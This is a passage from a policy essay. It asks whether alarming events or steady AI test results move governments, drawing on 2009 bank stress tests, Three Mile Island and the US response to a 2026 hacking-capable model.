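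The bank regulators of 2009 made the opposite choice, and a minister in another country can learn more about Bank of America from their results than about any AI model from the 2026 framework. An AI testing body would find it harder to follow their example because it has no public capital to offer. If it announced that a model had failed, the developer would lose sales and perhaps customers' trust, and nobody would cover the loss. The closest thing to public support so far came in June, when officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of its models before letting them return to the market. A standing offer of such help might make developers less afraid of a published failure. It would cost the government far less than $75 billion, but would probably reassure people less.

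### What alarm did, and what testers had made possible

These examples support the view that alarming events do more than test results to bring governments round. The Lewis panel's endorsement of the reactor method had little effect until a core melted, and bank regulators published their most candid results during a panic. CAISI had presumably completed most of its 40-odd evaluations before Mythos appeared, and White House policy had not changed. Evaluators who think that steady, careful results will persuade governments have to explain why so many such results seem to have had little effect.

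But the alarm of April 2026 came from test results. The actual incident came three months later, after the government had changed its position, whereas at Three Mile Island the accident came first. The size of the April result must be part of why it succeeded where earlier ones had not. It also helped that people whom officials trusted could check the flaws for themselves, that the danger was to banks with direct access to the Treasury, and that the government wanted to use the model itself. An evaluator with a worrying biology result has none of these advantages, except perhaps size.

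The other reading is that what governments could do once they were frightened depended on the tests and testers already in place. CAISI could sign agreements with three more companies in May because it had staff, methods and two earlier agreements to work from. American officials considering a review process looked at one that Britain was developing. This fits what happened in US cities, where officials were far more likely to adopt a tested letter if they were already sending a letter. It also fits the nuclear history. The accident helped a method that engineers had spent years building, whereas pressure in the 1960s, when there was no such method to use, led to a report that officials hid.

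One alarmed government is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but the example of the security agencies is hard to reconcile with this view.

The National Security Agency was running Mythos within weeks of its announcement, and could probably have tested models for the White House if CAISI had never existed. Existing testers sped up the response and focused it on hacking, but they may not have been necessary.

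Neither reading explains why the response was so weak. Between May and June the review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the idea of drug-style approval disappeared, although nobody had produced new evidence about the models. The people advising the president seem to have decided how far the government would go, and to have influenced the strength of the rule more than the tests or the intrusions did.

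CAISI's internal reports from before April 2026 would be the best evidence for choosing between the two readings. If CAISI used them to warn senior officials about rapid progress in hacking and nobody replied, then test results alone achieve little until someone important is frightened. If the reports never got beyond the Commerce Department, the problem was delivery, which a government could fix without waiting for an accident.
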